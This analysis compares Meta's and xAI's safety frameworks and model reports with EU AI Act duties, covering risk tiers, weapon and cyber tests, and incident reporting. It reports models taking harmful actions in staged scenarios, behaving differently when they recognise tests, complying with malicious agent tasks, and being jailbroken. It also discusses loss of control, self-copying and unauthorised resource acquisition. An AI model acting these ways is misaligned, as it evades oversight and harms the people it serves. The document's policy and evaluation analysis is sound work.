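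Muse Spark was released too late to qualify for the transition period. Meta gives its EU release date as "4/8/26", which is 8 April 2026 in American order and matches the launch date. A release on 4 August would also fall after the cut-off. Meta also says it rebuilt its methods from scratch for this model, so Muse Spark is unlikely to descend from a Llama model.

Outsiders often can't tell which releases share a training run. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found a training summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. One summary might be enough if Sol is built on Luna, but the researchers could not establish whether it is.

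Another option is to keep a model out of the EU, which Meta has tried to do with licence terms. It withholds the licence for Llama 4 and the image-reading models in Llama 3.2 from individuals living in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Llama 3.1 405B has no such exclusion. But the Llama 4 terms allow people in the EU to use products that other companies build on the model, so it is doubtful that Meta has kept it off the EU market altogether. In its guidelines, the Commission looks for a "clear and unequivocal" exclusion of both distribution and use. If a model has such an exclusion, a company that brings it into the EU inside its own product becomes the provider and takes on the duties.

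The duties can also apply to a model that a company keeps on its own servers. The European Commission considers that internal use counts as placing a model on the market if the model is essential to a service offered to people in the EU. If Meta ran an assistant for EU users on Muse Wonder, the duties would apply even if no European developer could access the model directly.

It is unclear whether Meta offers Muse Wonder in the EU. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an index of training summaries, lists Muse Spark, Muse Image and Muse Glimmer but not Muse Wonder, even among the models whose summaries it considers missing. Muse Wonder may be absent because it is not available in the EU, or because the index is incomplete. Meta had launched its Muse product in the UK by late November, according to *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) by the ICO, the British data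 protection regulator. The UK is outside the EU, so that launch does not trigger the Act.

A company can also keep a model below the threshold through distillation, which transfers some of a larger model's capabilities to a smaller one. Muse Glimmer, which Meta distilled from a larger model, has 30 billion parameters, so by the formula it would need more than 55 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 floating-point operations. However much computing power a provider puts into the larger model, only the part used to generate teaching material for the smaller one would count towards the smaller model's total.

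### Why open weights don't help at the top

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, and those outside the EU are also exempt from appointing a representative. Neither exemption covers models with systemic risk, so publishing such a model's weights does not remove these duties.

The European Commission justifies the open-source exemption by the transparency that open models already provide, since anyone can inspect the weights and read about the architecture. That transparency is a fair substitute for some paperwork, but not for the work that Article 55 requires, because being able to inspect a model doesn't make it less dangerous. If anything, open release makes some of that work harder, as users can remove the safeguards and the provider can't take the weights back.

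The licence must also grant the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute the model, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The Next Web adds that it may not contain a non-commercial clause or limit the number of users. Meta's Llama licences do not qualify because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. Llama 4's EU exclusion is a further obstacle.

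If Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta says, Meta will probably have the same duties under the EU AI Act whether or not it publishes the model's weights. Constantin wrote that this choice "decides what it owes under the EU AI Act", but that would be true only if the model carried no systemic risk. The choice could matter more for Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights Meta was planning to publish in September, but only if that model is below the systemic-risk threshold, the Commission hasn't designated it and Meta chooses a freer licence than it used for Llama.

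### Which company is the provider

The duties fall on the model's provider, and for Muse Spark Meta names its Irish subsidiary, Meta Platforms Ireland Limited. The Act allows this even if Meta's American staff built the model, because the provider need not be the developer. The subsidiary doesn't need an authorised representative because it is in the EU. Meta's summary covers only Muse Spark, so it does not establish who the provider of Muse Wonder would be.

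Grok's provider changed its name in the summer of 2026. xAI has been part of Elon Musk's space company, SpaceX, since February 2026, but the summaries dated 8 and 29 July still list the provider as xAI LLC of Palo Alto. The summary dated 12 August lists SpacexAI LLC at the same address, with the footnote "Formerly known as xAI LLC". This appears to be the same company under a new name, in which case its duties and its signature on the safety chapter carry over. Its authorised representative is still EDSR in Tallinn.

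SpaceX is not named as the provider, but it could still affect the size of a fine. Article 101 does not specify whether the turnover used to calculate the 3% ceiling includes the parent company's turnover. In competition cases, the Commission counts the whole corporate group. If it did the same here, the ceiling would depend on SpaceX's rocket and satellite revenue as well as Grok's revenue.

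## How Meta's safety framework and model reports compare with the duties

Meta publishes a safety framework for its most advanced models, as well as safety reports on individual releases. These documents cover most of what Article 55 requires on testing and on the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They are vaguer about incident reporting and security, and they leave out harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that signatories of the Code must assess.

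Meta does not present any of this as compliance with the AI Act. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from 7 April 2026, the day before the launch of Muse Spark, does not mention the Act. Neither do the summary, governance and security sections of its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, and the report's table of contents lists no chapter on legal compliance. The closest reference in those sections is to an internal review that checked the safeguards against "applicable legal and policy requirements". Meta may have sent the AI Office a gap analysis in confidence, but outsiders have to make the comparison themselves.

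### How the framework works

Meta starts from the harms it wants to prevent and works backwards. It defines eight "catastrophic outcomes" in three domains:

- **Cybersecurity:** much cheaper or easier attacks on organisations with normal defences; automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software; fraud, extortion and scams on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological weapons:** known medium-impact weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill; high-impact weapons, equivalent to known ones, in the hands of experts; new kinds of high-impact biological weapons.
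- **Loss of control:** losing the ability to check a model's safety before release; losing the ability to monitor it in operation.

For each outcome, Meta writes threat scenarios of how it could happen, then identifies the abilities a model would need to make a difference. In the scenario for software flaws, a model finds and exploits weaknesses that would take a team of human experts a month or more, at much lower cost than is possible without frontier AI. The model would have to work reliably in large, real codebases to do this, so Meta tests for that ability.

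Meta's framework covers an outcome only if it meets four criteria. Meta must be able to describe a plausible route to the outcome and simulate that route. The harm must be devastating and large in scale. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it today without general-purpose AI. And it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Because the comparison is with a world that has no general-purpose AI, a competitor's equally dangerous model should not lower a model's rating.

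Meta then assigns the model one of three risk levels, usually after testing a version without safeguards.

| Risk level | When a model reaches it | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Meta may deploy it |
| High | Deploying it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Meta tightens access to the weights, and deploys only with safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
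| Critical | Developing it further could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned deployment | The same conditions apply to deployment, and Meta continues development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |

A model "substantially contributes" to a scenario if it is a material factor in it. It "uniquely enables" a scenario if it is an essential controlling factor, which is a much stricter test.

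Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and its director of alignment and risk assign the level and decide whether to release a model. Meta relies on Wang both to promote its models in public and to hold them back if necessary. An internal governance team and the board oversee the process.

### The numbers in the framework

The clearest rule is for cybersecurity. Meta gives the model simple hacking exercises, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine, with ten attempts at each. If the model solves less than 75% of the exercises in every category, Meta rates its cyber risk as moderate or lower and requires no further tests. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk as high and holds back deployment until it has run harder tests. The rating stays high if, for example, the model gets through a realistic company network from start to finish without triggering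 an alert, or produces working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

For chemical and biological risks, Meta sets no numerical threshold for the high level. It compares the model with human experts where it can, and judges whether the model would remove an obstacle that currently stops attackers. It does give numbers for the safeguards. On BioTIER, a set of questions about information that could help someone develop biological weapons, a system must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, or 40% when testers use typical techniques for getting around safeguards. The 40% minimum is low, since a system could meet it while giving unsafe answers to most of the questions. Meta describes these figures as illustrative and says it may demand more where a model's abilities or deployment increase the risk.

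Meta tests for loss of control in two stages. The first uses fairly simple tests of whether a model has the basic abilities that would make loss of control possible, such as working alone on long technical tasks or behaving differently when it recognises a test. A model with these abilities goes on to harder, more realistic tests that also measure its tendencies. Meta's examples of acceptable results are a score of at least 40% on MASK, which measures whether a model stays honest under pressure, and at most 50% on Agentic Misalignment, which measures how often a model takes harmful actions in staged scenarios.

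The table compares these criteria with the results for Muse Spark and for its successor, from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

| Test | Meta's criterion | Muse Spark (April) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER, safe responses | At least 80% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| MASK, honest responses | At least 40% | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| Agentic Misalignment, harmful actions | At most 50% | 47.7% | 1.1% |

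Muse Spark narrowly met the criterion for harmful actions, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Meta published the limit the day before it launched the model, so it presumably knew roughly what the score was. The MASK criterion is also undemanding, given that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did worst of the four models Meta compared in April, scored 44.1%. Muse Spark 1.1 is far better on both tests, but a later model could fall back to the April level of harmful actions and still pass.

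### What Meta found in Muse Spark

Meta rated Muse Spark as high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. The model did substantially better than human experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta also found direct evidence of abilities that could help someone acquire, produce or release harmful agents. Meta designs its tests to show that a risk is absent, so the rating means it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack, not that anyone has shown the model can take a novice all the way to a weapon.

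Meta rated the cyber risk as moderate or lower. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the hacking exercises in Cybench, a public benchmark, on the first attempt, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Its score over ten attempts can only be higher, so it may well have crossed the 75% threshold in some category. But it solved none of the ten harder scenarios in CyScenarioBench.

Meta also rated the risk of loss of control as moderate or lower, because Muse Spark was too limited at sustained research and struggled to pursue a hidden goal alongside its main task. This rating is less certain because Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. In Meta's own tests, the model's output raised the possibility that it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% from internal ones. Meta then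 looked for effects on behaviour and found them in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities. That is somewhat reassuring, but Meta concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make a whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone can't exclude this.

Meta justified the release of Muse Spark by arguing that its safeguards had brought the chemical and biological risk down to moderate or lower. The system refuses dangerous requests, and Meta tries to detect and deter persistent misuse and monitors users' activity over time for suspicious patterns. Meta's main public evidence is the rate of safe responses, which on BioTIER was 98.0% for Muse Spark, 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, Muse Spark was weaker against persistent attackers. When another model tried over several turns to make it break Meta's general content rules,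 the attack succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Meta offered Muse Spark only inside its own products, without an interface for outside developers, so it concentrated on known weapons. It put off a full assessment of new kinds of biological weapon, although it believed that Muse Spark "may show similar risks" there. This delay is hard to reconcile with Article 55, which requires the provider to assess possible systemic risks and has no exception for those that seem less relevant to the first release. The same safeguards probably reduce this risk too, but Meta would have to show that.

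### Later Muse models

Meta has continued to publish assessments, though in varying detail. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version of Muse Spark that coordinates several agents to reason for longer, and gives it the same risk levels as Muse Spark.

Muse Spark 1.1 was a bigger change because Meta opened it to outside developers and it was much better at hacking. It solved 92.9% of the Cybench exercises on the first attempt. Meta could no longer rule out the high level for cybersecurity, even though the model still succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts at CyScenarioBench. Meta added safeguards for the developer interface and again concluded that the remaining risk was moderate or lower. As the model became more capable and its deployment riskier, Meta reassessed both, which is how the framework should work. But it again based the high chemical and biological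 rating only on known weapons. Deferring the assessment of new ones was easier to defend before outside developers had access.

LLM Reference's *Muse Models by AI at Meta* lists two Muse models with published weights, Muse Glimmer and the much larger Muse Spark Open. Meta's model card for the smaller one, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. The original Muse Spark report can't stand in for an assessment of Muse Spark Open, because Meta wrote it on the assumption that users had no access to the weights, and so did not test what happens when someone retrains the model for harmful purposes. Under the framework, Meta must update its report when a model goes from closed to open release. It must also train a test version on the dangerous subject to estimate how capable an attacker could make it.

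Much less information is available on Muse Wonder. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced on 12 October that the model was available to developers and to users of its coding product. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta could not rule out a high level of risk for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower in all three domains. The full report on Muse Spark came twenty days after launch. Meta promised a full report on Muse Wonder "soon", but nearly eight weeks later it does not seem to have published one.

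Under its framework, Meta is supposed to publish a report on each frontier release "in a timely manner". In April, Meta also promised that its reports would disclose "where our evaluations fell short", and a model card like the one Pogorelec describes is a poor substitute. The delay does not prove a breach, because Meta could have given the AI Office a full report in private, as signatories must by the time of release, and it may not offer Muse Wonder in the EU. Still, the public is least able to examine the safety case for Muse Wonder, the Muse model most likely to carry systemic risk.

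### Article 55, duty by duty

Meta's public documents contain some information on every duty. The table summarizes the comparison, with the duty to assess and mitigate risks split in two.

| Duty | Coverage | What is missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Largely covered | No fixed set of tests; no general access for independent evaluators |
| Risk assessment | Partly covered | Harmful manipulation, nuclear and radiological risks, gradual harms |
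| Risk mitigation | Covered in Meta's three domains | Low minimum for resisting attacks; few public details |
| Incident reporting | Partly covered | No deadline, definition or named authority |
| Cybersecurity | Partly covered | Physical infrastructure; measurable standards |

**Evaluation** is Meta's strongest area. Meta tests versions of its models without refusal training to see what they can do at their most dangerous, and it reports margins of error and competitors' scores. It also keeps some tests away from the teams that train the model, which makes it harder to train for a good score. Besides Apollo Research, Meta used other outside testers, who found a handful of ways around Muse Spark's safeguards. Meta fixed most of these before launch.

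Article 55 requires "standardised protocols and tools", but Meta says it has no fixed set of evaluations for every model because the science is still developing. The AI Office would probably accept this because Meta uses many public benchmarks. Meta involves external experts only "where appropriate", so independent researchers have no general right to test its closed models. Meta would have to explain this departure from the Code, though it does not necessarily breach the Act.

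**Risk assessment.** The main shortcoming is Meta's choice of risks. Within its three domains, Meta covers a model's development as well as its release, as Article 55 requires. It promises to assess regularly whether its internal use of a model could lead to catastrophe, and to give the relevant authorities a summary "as appropriate". It also releases early versions of a model to a small share of users and reports what it learns.

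Meta's framework requires it to define, implement and validate safeguards before deploying a model that reaches the high risk level, which fits the mitigation duty well. Meta does not publish all its safeguards, reasonably, because attackers would benefit from the details. The AI Office can demand them, so withholding them from the public is not a legal problem, but it makes Meta's conclusion that a model's risk is "moderate or lower" hard for anyone else to check.

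**Incidents.** Meta's framework describes a global programme for identifying incidents from internal and external sources and "reporting critical incidents as appropriate". It does not define a critical incident, set a deadline or name the AI Office. Article 55 sets no fixed deadline either, but under it providers must report every serious incident. Meta also promises to update a model's report after a major incident, but the update could come much later. If Meta's internal documents include a proper reporting procedure, the company could close this gap by showing the AI Office the few pages that describe it.

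**Cybersecurity.** Meta says that it keeps an inventory of model weights, gives each version a sensitivity score, restricts access, monitors continuously for theft or tampering, and studies likely attackers. These are sensible measures, but Meta describes them in half a page and does not say what kind of attacker they could stop. Article 55 also requires protection of the physical infrastructure, which Meta does not mention in the security section.

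In its framework, Meta qualifies its security promise more heavily for the models that most need protection. It promises tighter controls to prevent theft or tampering at the high risk level, but at the critical level it promises them only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

*Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reported that a flaw in Meta's Muse product could have let a user reach sensitive internal databases. A VM escape means breaking out of the isolated virtual machine in which a program runs. Meta fixed the flaw before launch, and the reported danger was to databases rather than model weights. But the late discovery suggests that a list of security practices is weak evidence without tests of whether they work.

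### The risks that Meta leaves out

Harmful manipulation is the most important omission. Meta gives no specific reason for it, but under its own criteria it could argue that the risk is neither immediate nor "net new", because manipulation of public opinion usually works gradually and predates general-purpose AI.

Meta has done some closely related work. Its framework covers large-scale scams, and it tested Muse Spark's skill at social engineering, or tricking people into giving something away. The model scored 57.3, above the three open-weight models in the comparison. Meta also measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and found it in 62.9% of cases. But scamming a victim and flattering a user are different from, say, shifting the views of many voters, and the table of contents lists no test of political persuasion.

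This gap matters more for Meta than for most developers because Meta puts its models into products with billions of users, and reach is part of the Act's definition of systemic risk. Article 55 does not list manipulation by name, so Meta could still argue that its models pose no systemic risk of this kind. But it would need evidence, and its framework provides none because it does not address manipulation.

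On nuclear and radiological risks, Meta does give a reason. It says the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is getting the material, not expert knowledge that an AI model could provide. For now it classes these risks as "emerging" and will keep consulting experts on whether and how to test for them. The argument is fairly convincing for nuclear weapons but less so for radiological ones, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and can use sources from hospitals or industry. Meta offers no separate argument for these. A short written assessment of each risk might satisfy the AI Office, even if it concluded that no special tests were necessary.

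Meta's criteria also exclude harms that build up slowly or that people can partly remedy. Meta calls these harms "serious" and says that other safety and integrity processes deal with them. That may be true, but there is little public evidence for it. In the Muse Spark report, Meta says it tested the product against its content rules across many languages and types of risk, but it publishes no numerical results. The Act does not require a systemic risk to be sudden or irreversible. It covers serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, which often develop over years.

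Meta recognises the problem in its discussion of loss of control, where it describes how people could gradually lose the ability to oversee AI as they rely on it more and their skills decline. Meta also lists this as an emerging risk, along with models that copy themselves or acquire resources without permission, because it considers the methods for testing these risks too immature. The Act does not explicitly let a provider postpone dealing with a risk on those grounds. But when nobody has a reliable test, the state of the art is low, so it may be enough for Meta to document what it knows and what it is doing to learn more.

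### The compute criterion

Meta applies the framework to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the Act's 10^25 threshold for presuming systemic risk. A model that uses 42 billion parameters per token, like Muse Spark Open, would pass the Act's threshold after about 40 trillion training tokens and Meta's after about 400 trillion.

Meta also has a capability criterion, so the difference matters less than it seems. A model counts as frontier AI, whatever its computing power, if it is reasonably likely to be more capable in one of the three domains than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models. It also counts if it is likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found capable of contributing substantially to a catastrophe without safeguards. Meta applied the framework to Muse Spark because it expected the model to exceed its existing ones. Since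 Meta then rated Muse Spark as high risk, any later model that is at least as advanced should also qualify.

Meta's framework would not require an assessment of a model above 10^25 operations that is weaker than Muse Spark in these domains. Llama 3.1 405B is probably such a model, so Meta may have to assess it under Article 55 from August 2027. Meta could easily fix this, as the framework lets it adopt another compute threshold when standards change.

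### From "stop" to "develop with mitigations"

In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta made the simpler promise that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical level and Meta could not mitigate the risk. The 2026 version has almost the same sentence without those words. Meta records in the change log that the action at the critical level changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and at the high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

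The two versions are closer than these labels suggest. Meta had already promised to stop only if it could not mitigate the risk. Under the new version, it must stop developing a critical model unless it has completed its risk assessments and has safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. However, the framework's summary table is looser, requiring only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", and Meta does not explain whether this means the same thing.

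The change at the high level immediately affected Muse Spark, which reached that level before safeguards. Meta launched the model one day after the new version of the framework came out. Taken literally, the earlier wording, "Do not release", would have ruled out the launch, though Meta might have replied that the safeguards had reduced the model's risk to moderate.

Meta says that the new version "strengthens the standards and safeguards for our most capable models". There is a good case for that:

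- A model can now reach the critical level if its continued development could *substantially contribute* to a threat scenario, which is easier to meet than the old test of uniquely enabling one. The change log describes a similar change at the high level, but Meta already defined that level partly by how much help a model gives an attacker, so the difference there may be smaller.
- Loss of control is a new domain.
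- Meta has committed itself to publishing a report on each frontier model and a description of how its models should behave.
- It promises to protect employees who report that it has broken the framework.

For the models that Meta builds now, these changes probably outweigh the softer labels, because they lead to more tests and require Meta to publish more of the results. All of this also brings the framework closer to Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate risks but does not explicitly require them to stop development.

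The new version is looser for a future model at the critical level. Outsiders could have checked fairly easily whether Meta had stopped developing a model, but they will find it much harder to check whether it has kept the risk "within acceptable levels", especially when Meta decides what is acceptable.

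## How xAI documents the safety chapter it signed

xAI's current safety framework took effect on 30 June 2026. It follows the Code's safety chapter almost step by step and covers all four risks that signatories must assess, including the harmful manipulation that Meta leaves out. But xAI's earlier frameworks set numerical criteria for releasing a model, and this one has none. The two model cards that xAI has published for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 contain no test of manipulation and little on loss of control. The AI Office may have received much more.

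(xAI's latest model cards carry its new trading name, SpaceXAI.)

### What the chapter requires on paper

xAI's signature covers all ten commitments in the chapter. Most of the resulting paperwork goes to the AI Office and stays there.

| Document or arrangement | What xAI must do | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Confirm it at least two weeks before launch and send it within five business days | AI Office, unredacted; the public gets a summary where systemic risk calls for one |
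| Model report | Deliver it by the time of release | AI Office; the public gets a summary on the same condition |
| Outside evaluation | Give independent evaluators free access and publish the criteria for choosing them | Anyone can read the criteria, and evaluators can normally publish their findings |
| Named responsibilities | Describe them in the framework | AI Office |
| Serious incident reports | File within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office |

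The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a signatory's framework to define measurable tiers for each of the four main risks, based on what a model can do. These must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The framework also describes the safeguards that each tier requires. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. At least once a year after launch, the company checks whether it has followed the framework and records any lapses.

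The European Commission lists four roles that a signatory has to assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (checking that the whole process works).

xAI does not label any of its frameworks as the public summary that the Code describes, nor its cards for Grok 4.20, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. No separate summary seems to be public. Outsiders have to rely on the frameworks and cards, and something missing from these could still be in the versions that the AI Office holds.

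### How the first frameworks worked

xAI began this work before it signed. In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft framework that covered only future models not yet in development, and promised an update within three months. In that draft, xAI put off choosing benchmarks and thresholds for malicious use. The update took six months. It came out on 20 August 2025, just under three weeks after xAI announced that it would sign the safety chapter.

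xAI's August framework (2025) covers malicious use and loss of control. For both, xAI measures how easily people can abuse a model, whether the model has worrying tendencies such as lying, and whether it has skills that could help an attacker.

The most developed part covers chemical and biological weapons. xAI identifies five critical steps in making such a weapon, from planning and evading supply controls to laboratory methods, and restricts its models from giving detailed help with them. It chose the steps with outside experts, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. AI-powered filters scan conversations for these topics and return a short refusal.

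xAI did less about other kinds of misuse. Outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional at realistic hacking, so for cyberattacks it relied on training the models to refuse clearly criminal requests. It judged the nuclear and radiological risk acceptable because its models had probably not learned any secret information and governments control the materials strictly.

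The framework set two numerical criteria for deployment:

- **Restricted questions.** The system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal test on biology and chemistry.
- **Honesty.** The model must lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK. In this benchmark, testers give a model a reason to lie, separately find out what it believes, and compare the two answers.

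The first criterion looks strict next to Meta's minimum of 80% safe responses on BioTIER, though the tests differ. Unlike Meta, xAI set no minimum for questions that use tricks to get around the safeguards. Even if the system answered only 1 in 20 attempts, at random, a persistent attacker who tried 14 versions of a question would have a better than even chance of getting an answer. Real refusals are not random, so the true odds could be much lower or higher.

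The honesty criterion is weak, since a model could lie 49% of the time and pass. Meta's minimum of 40% on the same benchmark is slightly weaker, if the two companies score it the same way.

xAI also left itself some room. It could let vetted users ask restricted questions, and it thought it "conceivable" that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified.

On 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) updated the framework to comply with California's law on frontier AI. It kept both numerical criteria and most of the text. The August version focused on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The new version uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. xAI also added reviews of test results before deployment, a review of catastrophic risks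 before extensive internal use, and periodic audits.

Neither version mentions the EU Code or treats harmful manipulation as a risk in its own right.

### What the Grok models scored

The scores below come from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which also gives results for Grok 4, and from SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). None of the three cards mentions the EU Code.

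| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, dishonest answers | 43% | 27% | 0.67% (new grading) | 1.90% (new grading) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, correct answers | 55% | 54% | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| WMDP-Bio, correct answers | 87% | 91% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| Dangerous biology requests refused | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | 97.9% | 100% |
| Dangerous chemistry requests refused | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | 96.7% | 100% |

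The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can troubleshoot virology experiments. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. On both tests, a higher score means a more dangerous model.

Grok 4 narrowly met the MASK criterion for honesty. Grok 4.20 did better, which xAI thinks may be because it follows instructions more closely. The apparent large improvement to 0.67% for Grok 4.5 is hard to interpret because xAI no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This change is reasonable, but xAI does not report what Grok 4.5 would have scored under the old rules. xAI also now treats the result as a "release indicator" instead of a test that a model can pass or fail.

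**Refusals.** Grok 4.5 failed to refuse 2.1% of the dangerous biology requests and 3.3% of the chemistry ones. Both rates would meet the old limit of 5% if the test is similar. xAI measured them with all its safeguards on. However, it says Grok 4.6 has extra filters only on "some deployment surfaces", which it does not list, so a customer who reaches the model through another company's service may not get the same protection.

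Grok 4.6 had mixed results against attempts to get around its safeguards. It gave forbidden help in 0.04% of xAI's standard attempts, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5. On StrongREJECT, a public test of the same thing, the figure rose from 1.5% to 3.9%.

Grok 4.20 had done much worse as an agent, carrying out tasks instead of just answering questions. It complied with 30% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, a public benchmark, and xAI promised to look into further safeguards. The cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 include no AgentHarm results, although xAI sells both models mainly for work as agents. Both cards include a hacking test, in which Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the harmful or borderline requests, compared with 35.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

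**Dangerous knowledge.** xAI concludes that Grok 4.6 would give limited practical help to "an already-trained actor". That is surprising because the model scored 67.4% on the virology test, compared with a human baseline of 22%. xAI noted in April that such baselines probably underestimate specialists working on their own subject, but the difference is large. Meta rated Muse Spark as high risk before safeguards partly because it beat human experts on similar tests. xAI's conclusion also doesn't address people with little training, who might benefit more.

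The Grok 4.20 card understates the model's abilities in one place. xAI writes that the model did worse than humans on a test of genetic cloning problems, but the card's table shows 67% for the model and 60% for humans.

### When the cards appeared

| Model | Release | Date on the card |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 |
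| Grok 4.1 | Gradual, from 1 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
| Grok 4.20 | Already public when xAI wrote the card | 7 April 2026 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 (14 July in the EU) | 14 July 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 |

Elon Musk launched Grok 4 on a livestream (Axios, *xAI debuts Grok 4*, 2025), and a week later Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released the model without a safety report. xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) six weeks after launch. Releasing the model without a report did not breach the Code, which xAI had not yet signed, and the Act's duties had not yet begun.

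xAI has been quicker since. It dated xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) the day of the launch and wrote that it had tested the model before release. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) came later in the rollout, when the model was already available to the public.

xAI's card for Grok 4.5 is dated 14 July, which xAI also gives as the model's release date in the EU. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch six days earlier, so the card looks late, like others before it, if measured from that report. The new framework took effect on 30 June, exactly two weeks before the EU release date, which is the minimum the Code allows. This could be a coincidence, but it suggests that xAI was working to the Code's timetable. xAI would have missed that timetable if people in the EU could already use the model on 8 July.

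Releasing documentation quickly has made it less accurate. Five days after publishing the Grok 4.6 card, xAI corrected several results, including those on hacking, self-harm and honesty. If its report to the AI Office contained the same figures, xAI would have had to correct the report too.

Grok 4.6 is a further-trained version of Grok 4.5, so xAI could reuse the parts of the earlier assessment that still applied. Such reuse is harder for Grok 4.7, which came out on 21 September with a new, larger base model, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026). Its successor, Grok 4.8, was still in beta in late November, according to Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026).

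### The June 2026 framework

The June 2026 version is largely a new document. xAI (2026) names the Code's four risks as its main risks and explains in a footnote that it arrived at them by following the safety chapter. The framework then goes through the steps the Code prescribes: identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and add safeguards.

Some of xAI's promises are stronger than before. It will go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, and it has removed the earlier passage about benefits outweighing risks. It will do a full risk assessment at least once a year, with smaller checks when it updates a model, after a serious incident, or when a new use makes the model riskier.

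But much of the text repeats the Code without describing what xAI does. For example, the Code lists methods a company can choose from to gather background information on a risk, including web searches, market analyses, reviews of training data and surveys of the public. xAI copies nearly the whole list in the same order, introduces it with "such as", and doesn't say which methods it has used or what it found.

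The August and December versions named the benchmarks that xAI used, the steps in weapon-making that it restricted and the organisations that advised it. The June version omits all of these, along with both numerical criteria.

### The ten commitments

The table compares xAI's public documents with each commitment in the chapter.

| Commitment | What xAI has published | What is missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
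| 1. Framework | A framework that follows the Code's structure | Changelog, forecasts of future risk levels, safeguards for each tier |
| 2. Risk identification | All four required risks | The scenarios that xAI says it has written |
| 3. Risk analysis | Detailed tests of biology, chemistry and hacking | Manipulation, most of loss of control, estimates of probability and severity |
| 4. Risk acceptance | A promise to proceed only if risks are acceptable | Any definition of acceptable |
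| 5. Safety mitigations | Refusal training, instructions to the model, filters, results under attack | Which products have which filters |
| 6. Security mitigations | A recognised security standard and the types of attacker considered | The security goal itself |
| 7. Model reports | Model cards | Reasons for judging the overall risk acceptable |
| 8. Responsibility | "Risk owners" | Who oversees them and who checks their work |
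| 9. Serious incidents | A promise to report on time | The deadlines and the authority |
| 10. Records and publication | A promise to document results | How long xAI keeps them; a labelled public summary |

**Risk acceptance** has the most serious gap. The June framework refers to "risk tiers" and thresholds but never defines them. Yet in the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI reports that the model scored below the framework's "safety thresholds" on dangerous knowledge, and cites the framework as the document that defines them.

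The thresholds are most likely in a fuller version that xAI has given to the AI Office, which the Code would allow. But xAI has no obvious security reason to withhold them, since it published two thresholds in 2025, and a maximum score on a virology test would be of little use to an attacker. If no fuller version exists, xAI is not meeting its commitments, because the Code requires measurable tiers.

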